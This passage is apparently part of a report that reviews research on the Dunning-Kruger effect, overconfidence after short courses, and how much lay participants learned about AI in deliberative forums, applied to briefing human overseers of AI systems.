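Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, offered a simpler explanation. (Krueger and Kruger are different psychologists.) People in general think they are better than average, and their estimates track their scores only loosely. When two measures are loosely related, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. This is called regression to the mean. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, illustrate it with height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not also be the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height, and this needs no explanation specific to short people.

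Suppose that people place themselves on average at the 65th percentile, that their estimates are as spread out as their true ranks, and that the correlation between the two is 0.3. Then the average estimate of people with a given rank is

$$\text{estimate} = 65 + 0.3 \times (\text{true rank} - 50)$$

The bottom quarter has an average true rank of 12.5, so its average estimate is about 54. The top quarter has an average true rank of 87.5, so its average estimate is about 76. Among the students who did the card puzzles in 1999, the bottom quarter estimated 53 and the top quarter 79.

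In this example, everyone is equally good at judging themselves, because the same formula applies to the whole group. Yet the bottom quarter's estimates are 41 points too high, while the top quarter's are only 11 points too low. General optimism adds 15 points to everyone's estimate. The loose correlation adds another 26 at the bottom and subtracts 26 at the top, where the two errors partly cancel.

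If people are less optimistic, the best performers can even look like the deluded ones:

| Average self-placement | Bottom quarter's estimate | Error | Top quarter's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 54 | 41 too high | 76 | 11 too low |
| 50 | 39 | 26 too high | 61 | 26 too low |
| 35 | 24 | 11 too high | 46 | 41 too low |

An experiment has produced something like the last row. As McIntosh and Della Sala recount, Katherine Burson and colleagues made a quiz harder in 2006 by demanding very precise answers. People of all abilities then rated themselves low, so the worst performers were fairly accurate and the best greatly underestimated themselves. The dual burden does not explain why skilled people would lose their insight when the quiz got harder.

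Krueger and Mueller reported that the lopsided errors in their own replication disappeared once they statistically removed either the optimism or the regression. They also found no evidence that any of several candidate variables explained the errors.

Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, showed that pairs of random numbers produce the same kind of chart. We therefore cannot tell from the chart whether the unskilled have a special problem. But the result does not show that people judge themselves well, since people whose self-estimates were random would have no self-knowledge.

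The real data from Nuhfer and colleagues are more encouraging. They had 1,154 people, from first-year students to professors, rate their ability to answer each of 25 questions about how science works and then answer them. When participants were grouped by academic rank instead of by score, first- and second-year students overestimated their scores by only 2.1 percentage points on average, and professors underestimated theirs by 2.4. But the students' errors were more widely scattered than the professors', and 13% of all participants overestimated themselves by more than 20 points. It probably also helped that people rated the same questions they then answered, which is easier than guessing one's rank among strangers.

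In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested the effect differently, reasoning that if low scorers have less insight, their estimates should be more scattered than other people's, or the line relating estimates to scores should bend. They looked for both patterns in a sample from the general community and found much less support for the effect than the 1999 paper had, according to *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022).

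Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the Dunning-Kruger effect to the limits of the scoring scale. A student who normally scores 95 out of 100 can't guess much too high, and one who scores near zero can't guess much too low. They fitted a model with these limits to the exam predictions of 665 students in Moscow and concluded that the effect is a statistical artefact. That conclusion seems too strong, because their near-perfect fit assumes prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13.

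### The replies

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression objection in 1999. They accepted that regression would produce some overestimation at the bottom, but argued that regression alone would make the errors at the top equally large. But general optimism is enough to make the errors unequal, as the worked case shows. The lesson experiment was a better answer, because regression doesn't explain why self-ratings would change after teaching.

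Some people in the bottom quarter of any test are there because they had a bad day, which exaggerates how badly the group judges itself. In a later reply, *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results on a course exam and used a second exam to work out how much luck was involved. Correcting for luck reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of 49 percentile points by only about five. The correction nearly doubled the slope of the line relating estimates to scores, but the line had been so flat that this changed little.

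Ehrlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern at a debating tournament where nobody learned the results until the preliminary rounds were over. The weakest quarter thought they had won nearly 59% of their debates but had won 22%. In other studies in the same paper, paying people to be accurate did not correct the overestimation.

These results show that poor performers do overestimate themselves, but not that they are unusually bad at judging themselves. Removing luck from the test scores still leaves a loose connection between people's beliefs about their ability and their actual ability, and that connection might be just as loose for everyone else. The same limit applies to a study that *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites in reply to McIntosh and Della Sala. The researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, so that the exam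 score did not both identify the weak students and measure their error. The effect shrank somewhat but did not disappear.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, come closest to separating the two explanations. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with 3,515 and 3,543 people, enough to compare people score by score and not just by quarters. In their model, a person begins with some belief about her ability, forms an opinion on whether each of her answers is right, and revises the belief accordingly. Leaving guessing aside, the chance that she thinks an answer is right is

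$$(1-\epsilon)\,P(\text{right}) + \epsilon\,(1-P(\text{right}))$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that she misjudges her own answer. At 0.5 she might as well toss a coin. Even with $\epsilon$ at zero, low scorers in the model overestimate themselves, because they sensibly combine a bad result with an earlier belief that they were reasonably able.

Jansen and colleagues then compared a version where $\epsilon$ is the same for everybody with one where it is higher for low scorers. The second version fitted better on both tests, with strong statistical evidence. In the best fit, $\epsilon$ fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score on the grammar test, and from 0.50 to 0.35 on the logic test.

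So low performers seem to be worse at judging their answers, as Kruger and Dunning said. But the difference is modest, and on these figures even the best performers are poor judges of individual answers. Letting $\epsilon$ vary reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, so most of what the model explains doesn't depend on low performers having a special deficit in judgment.

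McIntosh and Della Sala describe an experiment that points the same way. People tried to touch dots on a screen, and the less accurate ones overestimated their success and had poorer insight into individual attempts. The researchers then gave inaccurate people bigger dots and accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The difference in insight remained, but the inaccurate people no longer overestimated themselves more than the others did. The experiment does not decisively test the dual burden, because Kruger and Dunning had already exempted tasks that depend on physical skill. A bad golfer, for example, can see where the ball went.

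Some of this dispute matters little to an employer because, as Dunning points out, the misjudgements exist whatever causes them. An agency that lets trainees decide whether they need more training will miss many who do. It would also be wrong to assume that the trainees who pass are good judges of their own work.

### The curve with the early peak

Almost all of the evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect compares different people at one moment, but the chart that usually illustrates it online appears to follow one person through learning. In the chart, confidence rises quickly to a peak called "Mount Stupid" after a little experience, collapses, and then climbs slowly as the person gains expertise.

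The popular chart in which confidence peaks after a little learning is not in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 paper. The paper's four figures plot students' self-ratings against their test results, and none has time or experience on an axis. The worst students were also not the most confident, since the bottom quarter ranked themselves lower than the top quarter ranked themselves in logic, grammar and the card puzzles. McIntosh and Della Sala call the popular curve a "fictional figure" and its peak an artistic invention, and suggest that its real message is Alexander Pope's line that a little learning is a dangerous thing.

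Measuring people's skill and confidence once doesn't show how their confidence changed as they learned. Suppose trainees all place themselves at the 65th percentile on their first day and keep that estimate, while some become much more skilled than others. At any later date, the least skilled would be the most overconfident, even though nobody's confidence had changed.

Some of Dunning's evidence concerns people in training. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, and only three of those 36 realised it before they watched a video of their own performance. After watching it, 17 did. So few may have realised it at first only because nearly every student, good or bad, assumed they had passed, much as overseer B gives every output the same 80%. The effect of the video is more useful to anyone designing a briefing, since seeing their own work helped 14 more students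 recognise that they had failed, though 19 still didn't.

Dunning also reports that the effect is strongest where people hold a systematic misconception. For example, some people work out what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest by adding £5 a year. They confidently answer £200, but the right answer is about £265. People with no theory of how the money grows are more aware that they don't know. A briefing could accidentally teach this kind of misconception. The recruiter who comes back from her course and moves up everyone with a career gap always gets an answer from her rule, but she gets no sign when it is wrong.

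One passage in the 1999 paper's discussion comes close to the popular curve. In it, Kruger and Dunning suggest that people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to think they could produce a right answer. Hardly anyone who hasn't learned how thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. A briefing on AI might teach people enough to start overestimating themselves. But none of the paper's four studies tested Kruger and Dunning's suggestion. A test would require measuring the same beginners' confidence and skill repeatedly as they learn.

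## Does a short course raise confidence faster than skill?

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, tracked beginners' confidence and accuracy in four of their six studies. Participants practised an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms. Each symptom made a disease more or less likely, but none was conclusive.

The beginners did not start out overconfident. Duke reports in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, a short account of the experiments, that at first they were right about 55% of the time and thought they were right 50% of the time. After only a few cases, their confidence surged past their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call the "beginner's bubble". Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, and later rose again. The popular "Mount Stupid" curve is right about the quick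 early climb, but it then shows confidence collapsing, whereas these beginners' confidence only levelled off.

Sanchez and Dunning traced the bubble to theories that people formed after a handful of cases, with much enthusiasm and many errors. Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose every patient has disease A or disease B, and a beginner looks at six symptoms that have nothing to do with which one it is. Each symptom appears at random in half of all patients. The chance that a particular symptom lines up perfectly with the diagnosis in the first three patients, in one direction or the other, is one in four. The chance that at least one of the six does so is

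$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^6 \approx 0.82$$

A beginner who looks for a rule after three patients will therefore usually find a worthless one. After ten patients, the chance of finding such a rule is only about 1%, so a few more cases would expose the bad rule, provided that she learns the right diagnosis each time. A trainer who illustrates an AI system's failures with three memorable examples may lead an overseer to look for rules in the same way, and the overseer may never see seven more cases with the correct answers.

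Beginners' initial humility seems to contradict the 1999 studies, in which the worst performers greatly overestimated themselves. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022), a review article, deals with this by separating "rank beginners", who have learned nothing and know that they are bad at the task, from beginners who have learned a little. The Cornell undergraduates in the 1999 studies had used English grammar for years, so they were hardly rank beginners. Many lay overseers are probably rank beginners in AI before their briefing, and the briefing moves them into the group more prone to overconfidence.

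### People who know some science

Sanchez and Dunning found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in their last two studies, which looked at financial literacy across adult life. People's ratings of their own financial knowledge rose quickly in young adulthood, then levelled off until late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily throughout. These studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so differences between generations could explain part of the pattern.

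Lackner, Francisco and colleagues analysed four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years, in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes towards science* (2023). Respondents marked statements about science as true or false, or answered "don't know". They treated a high ratio of wrong answers to "don't knows" as a sign of overconfidence, since a wrong answer suggests the respondent thought they knew. Overconfidence was highest among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes towards science.

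Guessing could produce some of this pattern. Suppose two people know none of the answers to 12 questions. One admits it and scores zero. The other guesses every time, gets about six right, and so appears to have intermediate knowledge and extreme overconfidence. But guessing is probably not the whole explanation. The team also used two direct measures of confidence, and these too rose faster than knowledge, according to *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a statement from LIP, the Portuguese laboratory that led the project. LIP adds that the study does not establish cause and effect. People who are already confident may learn a moderate amount of science and then stop.

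### Claiming to know terms that do not exist

An overseer will eventually meet something her course left out, and she needs to notice when that happens. Overclaiming tests use invented terms to measure whether she does.

In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning compared students in an introductory finance class with students in a different class. After the course, the finance students claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives, so they were probably not just showing off.

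A psychology and law class produced the same result. In the talk *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning (2026) said that 83% of the students in that class claimed some knowledge of the invented concepts, far more than in the comparison class. Two years later, the researchers contacted as many people from both classes as they could, and those who had taken the course still overclaimed more. "Some knowledge" could mean a vague feeling of having heard a term, so the difference between the classes is better evidence that the course had an effect than the 83% alone.

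However, students choose their classes, and people who sign up for finance may already tend to overclaim about it. To address this, Atir and Dunning ran two further experiments in which they randomly assigned people in an imaginary consulting job to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. The GPS group claimed to know more bogus GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had never covered, even after the researchers adjusted for test performance. The result about real material is the most relevant to oversight, because the things an overseer doesn't know about an AI system are real and can matter.

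Atir and Dunning found two causes. The first is that trainees feel like experts and infer that they must know whatever belongs to the subject. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning had already reported some evidence for this in 2015. When they made people feel more expert in geography, without teaching them any, those people claimed to know places that don't exist. A briefing that ends with an easy quiz and a certificate might have a similar effect.

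The second cause is that an introductory course gives people a schema, a rough mental outline of the subject, and a made-up term can fit into it. A caseworker who has never heard of a neural network has nothing to connect with "lateral weight folding", the invented term suggested earlier for a caseworkers' test. After a two-day course, she knows that a network has layers and adjustable numbers called weights, so she can work out something the term might plausibly mean. She may then find it hard to tell this guess from a memory of the course.

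Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning pooled 17 studies in 2024 and found that people who actually knew more about a subject overclaimed less, especially among those who considered themselves experts, though they call this protection "modest". Malina (2025), in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one nonexistent medical term. An introductory course therefore reduces overclaiming by adding knowledge but increases it by making people feel like experts. In the experiments on introductory education, the increase was larger than the reduction.

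These experiments didn't test whether the people who claimed to know fake terms made bad decisions. One likely harm is that people don't ask about terms they think they know. Suppose a supplier tells a company board that its hiring system has passed a "counterfactual parity audit". A director with no training may ask what that means, but one who took a course last month may nod, because she knows what "counterfactual" and "audit" mean and can guess the rest.

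### Training people to compare faces and spot lies

Police forces and passport agencies train staff to judge whether two photographs show the same person. These courses are a useful comparison for briefing lay overseers because they are short and the judgements have right answers. Many organisations also treat attendance as proof of competence. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) tested four of these courses by giving trainees and a comparison group equally difficult sets of photographs before and after the training.

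Two of the courses take an hour online. Sixty psychology students who took one or the other improved no more on any of three tests than 30 students who took a health and safety course. The results were at least 33 times more likely if the courses do nothing than if they work.

Another course lasts half a day and has an experienced instructor. The 204 trainees worked for an Australian government agency and had spent an average of seven years in a role that involved comparing faces. They did not improve on any of the three tests either, nor did the 99 who had never had such training. Yet 93% of the trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the comparison group.

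The comparison group makes the gap between 93% and 31% hard to interpret. Its members were online workers who had taken a course in conflict resolution, so they had little reason to think they had become better at comparing faces. Towler and colleagues also did not measure whether trainees were too sure about particular pairs of photographs, which is different from believing they had improved. But trainees did not improve on average, so the 93% who believed they had improved cannot all have been right unless the other 7% got much worse.

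The longest course lasted three days and taught 32 police officers and civilian staff in Britain to compare faces feature by feature. They improved slightly, to 93%, on a test with good studio photographs. On pairs that resembled their real work, such as a mugshot beside a blurry security-camera image, they scored 72% after the course. The comparison group, university students who had taken courses already known to be useless, scored 71%.

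Long experience doesn't necessarily help either. Towler and colleagues cite an experiment in which passport officers did a task from their daily work, looking for a particular person among faces picked out by facial recognition software. The officers were wrong more than half the time, no better than untrained people.

Training can also make people's judgements less accurate. Kassin and Fong, in *I'm Innocent!* (1999), had 16 people commit a mock crime, such as vandalism or shoplifting, or do something similar but innocent. All of them then denied the crime under interrogation. Forty observers watched the recordings and judged who was lying. Observers first trained to look for verbal and nonverbal signs of deception were less accurate than untrained observers, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgements.

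The trained observers had learned supposed signs of lying from a well-known interrogation manual, such as looking away, putting a hand over the mouth and shifting about unnaturally. Research has not found that these signs reliably go with lying. Observers can still find a bad cue in every recording and cite it, which may be why the trained group gave more reasons. An overseer who learned that AI errors come with clumsy wording would likewise be relying on a bad cue if the system's errors were fluent.

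Kassin and Fong's result is probably worse than typical. It comes from only 40 observers, and a meta-analysis of 11 studies found that lie-detection training raises accuracy by about 4%. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe the improvements from such training as small and unreliable. Training that slightly improves accuracy would still leave people overconfident if it raised their confidence by more.

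### Courses that narrowed the gap

Some courses have brought confidence and knowledge closer together. At a large university in the American Midwest, 1,317 students answered five factual questions about politics at the start and end of an introductory course on American government, and rated how confident they were that they understood the five topics. The researchers put both results on a scale from 0 to 5. In an introductory biology course at another American university, students predicted their exam scores just before each exam. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* (Osterhage et al., 2019) tested whether early teaching about self-assessment would make the predictions more accurate. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* (Osterhage, 2021) later compared students who did and didn't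 take a voluntary practice test.

| Group | Average score | Average self-estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government, start of course | 3.7 out of 5 | 2.7 out of 5 | 1.0 too low |
| American government, end of course | 3.9 out of 5 | 3.3 out of 5 | 0.6 too low |
| Biology, first exam, ordinary teaching | 71% | 85% | 14 points too high |
| Biology, first exam, self-assessment teaching | 78% | 81.5% | 3.5 points too high |
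| Biology, first exam, no practice test | 71.4% | 81.4% | 10.0 points too high |
| Biology, first exam, practice test | 78.0% | 84.6% | 6.6 points too high |

(In the last three rows, the self-estimate is the average score plus the average gap.)

In the government course, confidence rose three times as much as knowledge. The gap between them narrowed only because the students started underconfident, and the same course would have widened it in a class that started overconfident. It is also doubtful that the students were underconfident, because the confidence and knowledge scales don't measure the same thing. For example, a student who chose the middle confidence rating for elections and got the one question on elections right counted as underconfident by half a point.

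The weakest students in the government course seem to have gained most. Those who began with two or fewer right answers out of five improved from an average of 1.7 to 3.2, and almost half of the overconfident students in this group stopped being overconfident. Students who began with five right answers lost 0.6 points on average, though the course presumably didn't make them forget things. Regression to the mean could explain both changes on such a short quiz, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the teaching.

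The biology experiment had better comparisons. One class of 290 students got the self-assessment teaching. A class of 251 took the same exam with a different instructor and without that teaching, and a class from the previous semester had the same instructor. On the first day, the 290 took a 25-question test on material from the whole course, then estimated their scores before the instructor showed them the real ones. While 57% thought they had scored above 70%, only 11% had. In a discussion of less than 20 minutes, the instructor explained that people tend to overestimate themselves. In another short discussion about a week later, the instructor said that rereading notes creates an illusion of understanding and advised students to attempt whole practice exams before looking at the answers. The other class had the same practice exams but not this advice.

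On average, the 290 students overestimated their first exam score by 3.5 points, compared with about 14 the semester before. About three points of that improvement came from lower predictions and the other seven from higher scores, probably because students had studied better. This is a good result for an employer, since the trainees knew more and were less overconfident. But it is weak evidence that a warning can teach people to recognise their limits, because the students' predictions became more accurate mainly through higher scores. The weakest quarter still overestimated their scores by 18 points, down from 32.

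The voluntary practice tests show this even more clearly. Students who took one before the first exam predicted higher scores than those who didn't. The gap between their predicted and actual scores was smaller only because their actual scores were higher by an even larger margin. Keen students may also be more likely to take practice tests. On the three later exams, the difference in the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. Practice tests did not reduce overconfidence among the weakest quarter of students, although practice scores predicted exam scores quite well and could have warned them.

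Hall and Smith (2025), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, gave students in an introductory political science course feedback on their political knowledge over 11 semesters. The feedback made no difference to the students' overconfidence, mainly because they had shown little to begin with.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers tested. The biology and government students answered questions about material from their courses, while Atir and Dunning asked about things that no course had covered. Both results could be true of the same person. Imagine a caseworker who takes a course covering 50 ideas about AI, while another 50 that matter to her job are left out:

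| | Ideas she knows | Ideas she thinks she knows | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught ideas, before the course | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Taught ideas, after the course | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Untaught ideas, before the course | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Untaught ideas, after the course | 5 | 20 | 15 |

She has learned a great deal, but her total overestimate has grown from 13 ideas to 17. An exam on the course would show that her self-assessment had become much more accurate, while an overclaiming test would show that it had become much less accurate. Most end-of-course exams cover only what the trainer taught, so they would miss the growth in her overestimate. This matters because a new kind of failure in an AI system is likely to be something the trainer didn't teach.

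The choice of measure matters too. An overclaiming score only detects claims to too much knowledge, so it can't show whether a course has given timid people justified confidence. The gap between average confidence and average score can show this, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. By the final exam in an ordinary semester of the biology course, students underestimated themselves by 2.2 points on average, even though the weakest quarter still overestimated themselves by six.

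Feedback seems to help, but how much depends on what people learn from it. Every face-comparison course that Towler and colleagues reviewed included exercises with feedback, and the zombie-disease beginners learned from case after case, yet confidence still outpaced skill. Someone who gets seven or eight face pairs out of ten right during a course may be pleased, unless she knows she would have done equally well the day before. Before taking the second round of tests, the half-day trainees said they had improved, so they could not yet compare their results. Only two of the 11 courses mentioned research on how often people get such comparisons wrong.

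The biology students, by contrast, predicted their score on each whole exam and later saw the real one. Over four exams in a semester, with no special teaching about self-assessment, their average overestimate of 14 points disappeared. This took 16 weeks, much longer than a briefing, and about 5% of students were still badly wrong at every exam. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* reports two further studies in which the weakest students' predictions hardly became more accurate from one exam to the next.

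Trainers could apply the same method to what a briefing leaves out. They could ask people to predict their scores on a practice test that mixes taught material, real material from outside the course and a few invented terms, then show them where they went wrong. None of these studies tried this, but one experiment suggests that a warning would help somewhat. Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* describes a 2015 test by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning in which half the participants learned beforehand that some terms were fake. The warned participants claimed to know fewer of the fake terms, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable still claimed more than the rest.

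## How much do ordinary people learn about a technical subject in a few days?

Unlike trainee face examiners or biology students, citizens who advise on a policy are briefed so that they can discuss the subject and form a view, and they don't have to pass a test. The EPFL assembly reported no test of its members' knowledge. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues run at Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, include a short knowledge test.

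### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of people, brief them, and survey them again. The briefing materials, which a committee of advisers checks beforehand, set out policy proposals with arguments for and against. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, agree on questions, and put them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions.

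Both surveys include a few multiple-choice questions about the subject. The simplest measure of learning is the rise in the share of right answers, and a control group allows a better one:

$$\text{learning} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{participants}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

The second bracket takes out whatever people would have picked up anyway, for instance from the news.

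### A weekend on AI glasses

In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford lab held deliberative polls on AI wearables, such as glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. About 300 people took part in the United States and 250 in India, according to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026). They considered whether the glasses should record without being told to, and who should make the rules for using them in public, at work and at home. The report also states that Meta's wearables teams receive briefings on the results.

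The American sample had 319 people, according to the US report by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They met by video on a platform that used AI to manage the speaking queue and prompt quiet people to talk. Beforehand, they could question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% did. The report doesn't give the length of the sessions, but Democracy Technologies, an online publication, reported that an earlier Meta forum in the same format had two sessions of about three hours each, on successive days. If the 2025 event was similar, participants had about six hours of discussion and expert answers, plus whatever they read at home.

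The American participants answered five knowledge questions before and after:

| Question | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is (the most advanced models) | 51.2% | 78.7% | +27.5 |
| What a hallucination is (a false statement that a model makes up) | 38.4% | 55.0% | +16.6 |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% | +14.1 |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% | +7.2 |
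| What kind of data large language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% | +1.4 |

On average, participants answered 1.9 of five questions correctly before the forum and 2.5 after it. All the gains except the last were statistically significant. The Stanford lab concluded that the forum had clarified definitions but "did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works".

That is a fair reading of the table, but the results may reflect what the organisers taught as much as what people can learn. The briefing materials defined frontier AI and AI wearables and covered the technology's uses and limitations and the policy proposals. Someone deciding whether glasses should record strangers has little need to know how a model learns, and the organisers may have spent little time on that.

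An earlier forum makes this excuse less convincing. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford asked 1,545 people in four countries what rules AI chatbots should follow. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum*, note that the briefing materials contained all the information that participants needed for the knowledge questions. The results were still uneven:

| Right answers, before and after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
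|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a hallucination is | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| How chatbots work | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| What data large language models train on | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |

In every country, people learned most about hallucinations and much less about how chatbots work. But the Germans learned a good deal about training data, so a weekend can teach at least some people about that too. The Indian participants in the 2025 forum had results closer to the Americans'. Their share of right answers rose from 57% to 75% on frontier AI and from 39% to 48% on hallucinations, but didn't change significantly on how models learn or what data they use.

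Only 12% of Americans answered the question about data correctly before the 2025 forum, while picking at random from four options would give 25%. Perhaps most of them had the same wrong idea, or perhaps the question had several right answers and people had to choose all of them, so someone who knew most of the answer would score the same as someone who knew nothing.

None of the five questions tested whether participants could predict what a model would do in a new situation or find a hallucination in a chatbot's answer. After a weekend on AI, 45% of the Americans could not even pick out the definition of "hallucination", which is probably the word on the list that a reviewer of AI outputs most needs to know.

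In a separate forum in November 2025, another 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* concentrate on opinions and give no knowledge scores, so they can't confirm the pattern. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks but more open to it if a person had to approve the final action. That safeguard would make every user a reviewer, and it depends on users knowing when to refuse.

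### Would the scores have risen anyway?

The control group in the wearables forum should help answer this, but the US report compares it with the participants only on age, sex, education, place of residence and initial opinions. The report doesn't give the control group's size or knowledge scores. The 2023 knowledge table also covers only participants, although 1,108 people in the control groups completed both surveys.

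The 27-point gain on frontier AI is too large to explain by people having seen the question before. The cause of the seven-point gain on how models learn is less certain. If the control group had improved by three points, the forum would account for only about four. If the control groups answered the same knowledge questions, Stanford could settle this by publishing their scores. It could do the same for an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists 202 national participants and 273 national controls for that poll.

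Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because attending a forum takes more effort than answering a survey. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, and a third expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 39% took part, while 74% of the 1,502 people in the control groups completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably keener to learn about them than people who express interest but don't attend. Any agency that trains volunteers as overseers and judges the course by how much they learned would face the same problem.

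### Correcting for guesses

Some right answers are lucky guesses, which one might expect to exaggerate learning. Cor and Sood (2016), in *Guessing and Forgetting*, showed that they usually do the opposite. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that a share $K$ of people know an answer before the briefing, a further share $L$ learn it, and of those who don't know it, a share $g$ guess it right. Then:

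$$\text{before} = K + g(1-K)$$

$$\text{after} = K + L + g(1-K-L)$$

$$\text{after} - \text{before} = L(1-g)$$

The measured gain is smaller than the true gain, $L$, because some people who learned the answer had already guessed it correctly. If everyone who didn't know the answer picked at random from four options, the measured gain would be a quarter smaller than $L$.

Cor and Sood built a fuller statistical model, which assumes that people don't forget what they know over such a short period, and applied it to deliberative polls. Their estimates of learning were about 13% higher than the raw ones. The simple version above would give the same increase if about one in nine people who didn't know an answer guessed it right.

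A correction of that size would change the AI forum's results only slightly, raising the gain on frontier AI from 27.5 points to about 31 and the gain on how models learn from 7.2 to about 8.

The simple version also assumes that people are as willing to guess after the briefing as before, but a weekend of discussion could well make them more willing. Suppose that 70% of participants don't know how models learn, either before or after. If one in ten of them guesses right beforehand and two in ten afterwards, because fewer choose "don't know", the score rises by seven points, about the same as the observed gain on this question, although nobody has learned anything.

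Chang and colleagues found that, in the 2023 data, scores on questions with a single right answer rose most where "don't know" answers fell most. They take this to mean that participants were acquiring new knowledge and not just correcting mistaken beliefs, which is probably right for the large gains on questions about hallucinations. But the same pattern would appear if participants had switched from answering "don't know" to guessing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing whether wrong answers also became more common.

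### When a panel studies for most of a week

Some citizens' panels study for much longer than the Meta forums did. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon set up in 2009, 20 to 24 voters spend four to five days studying a proposed law before a public vote. They hear from neutral experts and from campaigners on both sides, then write a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments. The state prints this statement in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

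Researchers have studied these panels thoroughly, but the large experiments tested the voters who read the panels' statements, so they don't directly measure what the panelists learned in a few days. Gastil (2023) pooled results from 13 reviews in Oregon and other states between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 registered voters and 82 factual claims. Researchers randomly chose which voters would read the panel's statement, while the others saw the official voter guide or nothing. All of them then judged whether claims from the statement were true or false, and those who had read it knew more.

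The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after scores from the AI forums. It shows that people can learn facts about a policy from one page that takes a few minutes to read. It is weaker evidence of the panel's own understanding, because the questions came from the statement and tested whether readers took in what the panel had written. To write an accurate page, though, a panel needs to have grasped the main facts, or at least known which expert to believe.

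The Oregon model is attractive for citizens setting limits on AI because a small group can spend a week on the subject and give everyone else a short summary.

### Who learns most, and how much they keep

Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, used the same 13 reviews and found that, on the whole, the statements don't mainly help people who are already well placed. Voters gained about the same amount regardless of their education, sex, age or interest in politics. Asian, Black and Hispanic voters gained slightly less than white voters, and middle-income voters gained slightly more than richer or poorer voters. Neither prior knowledge nor faith in public deliberation explained these differences. Ársælsson and Gastil cite an earlier analysis of some of the reviews that found larger gains among people who knew less to begin with.

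Some apparent differences in learning are differences in guessing. When Cor and Sood corrected for guessing, the gap between men's and women's learning in deliberative polls disappeared, and the gap in their prior knowledge halved. An agency that chose its overseers by their raw scores on a short quiz could therefore favour people who are willing to guess, which is a poor trait in overseers because they need to admit doubt.

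Differences between countries were larger than most of these. In 2023, German participants gained 20 points on hallucinations, while Brazilian participants gained seven. The forum ran separately in each country, in that country's language, so differences in the samples, translation or discussions could have contributed.

Luskin and Fishkin's *Deliberation and Learning* covers a longer series of 22 polls and reports that many participants learn a lot. It also reports that the people who know most by the end account for a disproportionate share of the change in the group's opinions. This is reassuring if those people gained their knowledge at the event, but less so if they arrived knowing more than the rest and persuaded them. The paper examines both participants' starting knowledge and how much they read of the briefing material, which organisers send out some weeks ahead. Some of what people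 seem to learn over the weekend may come from that earlier reading.

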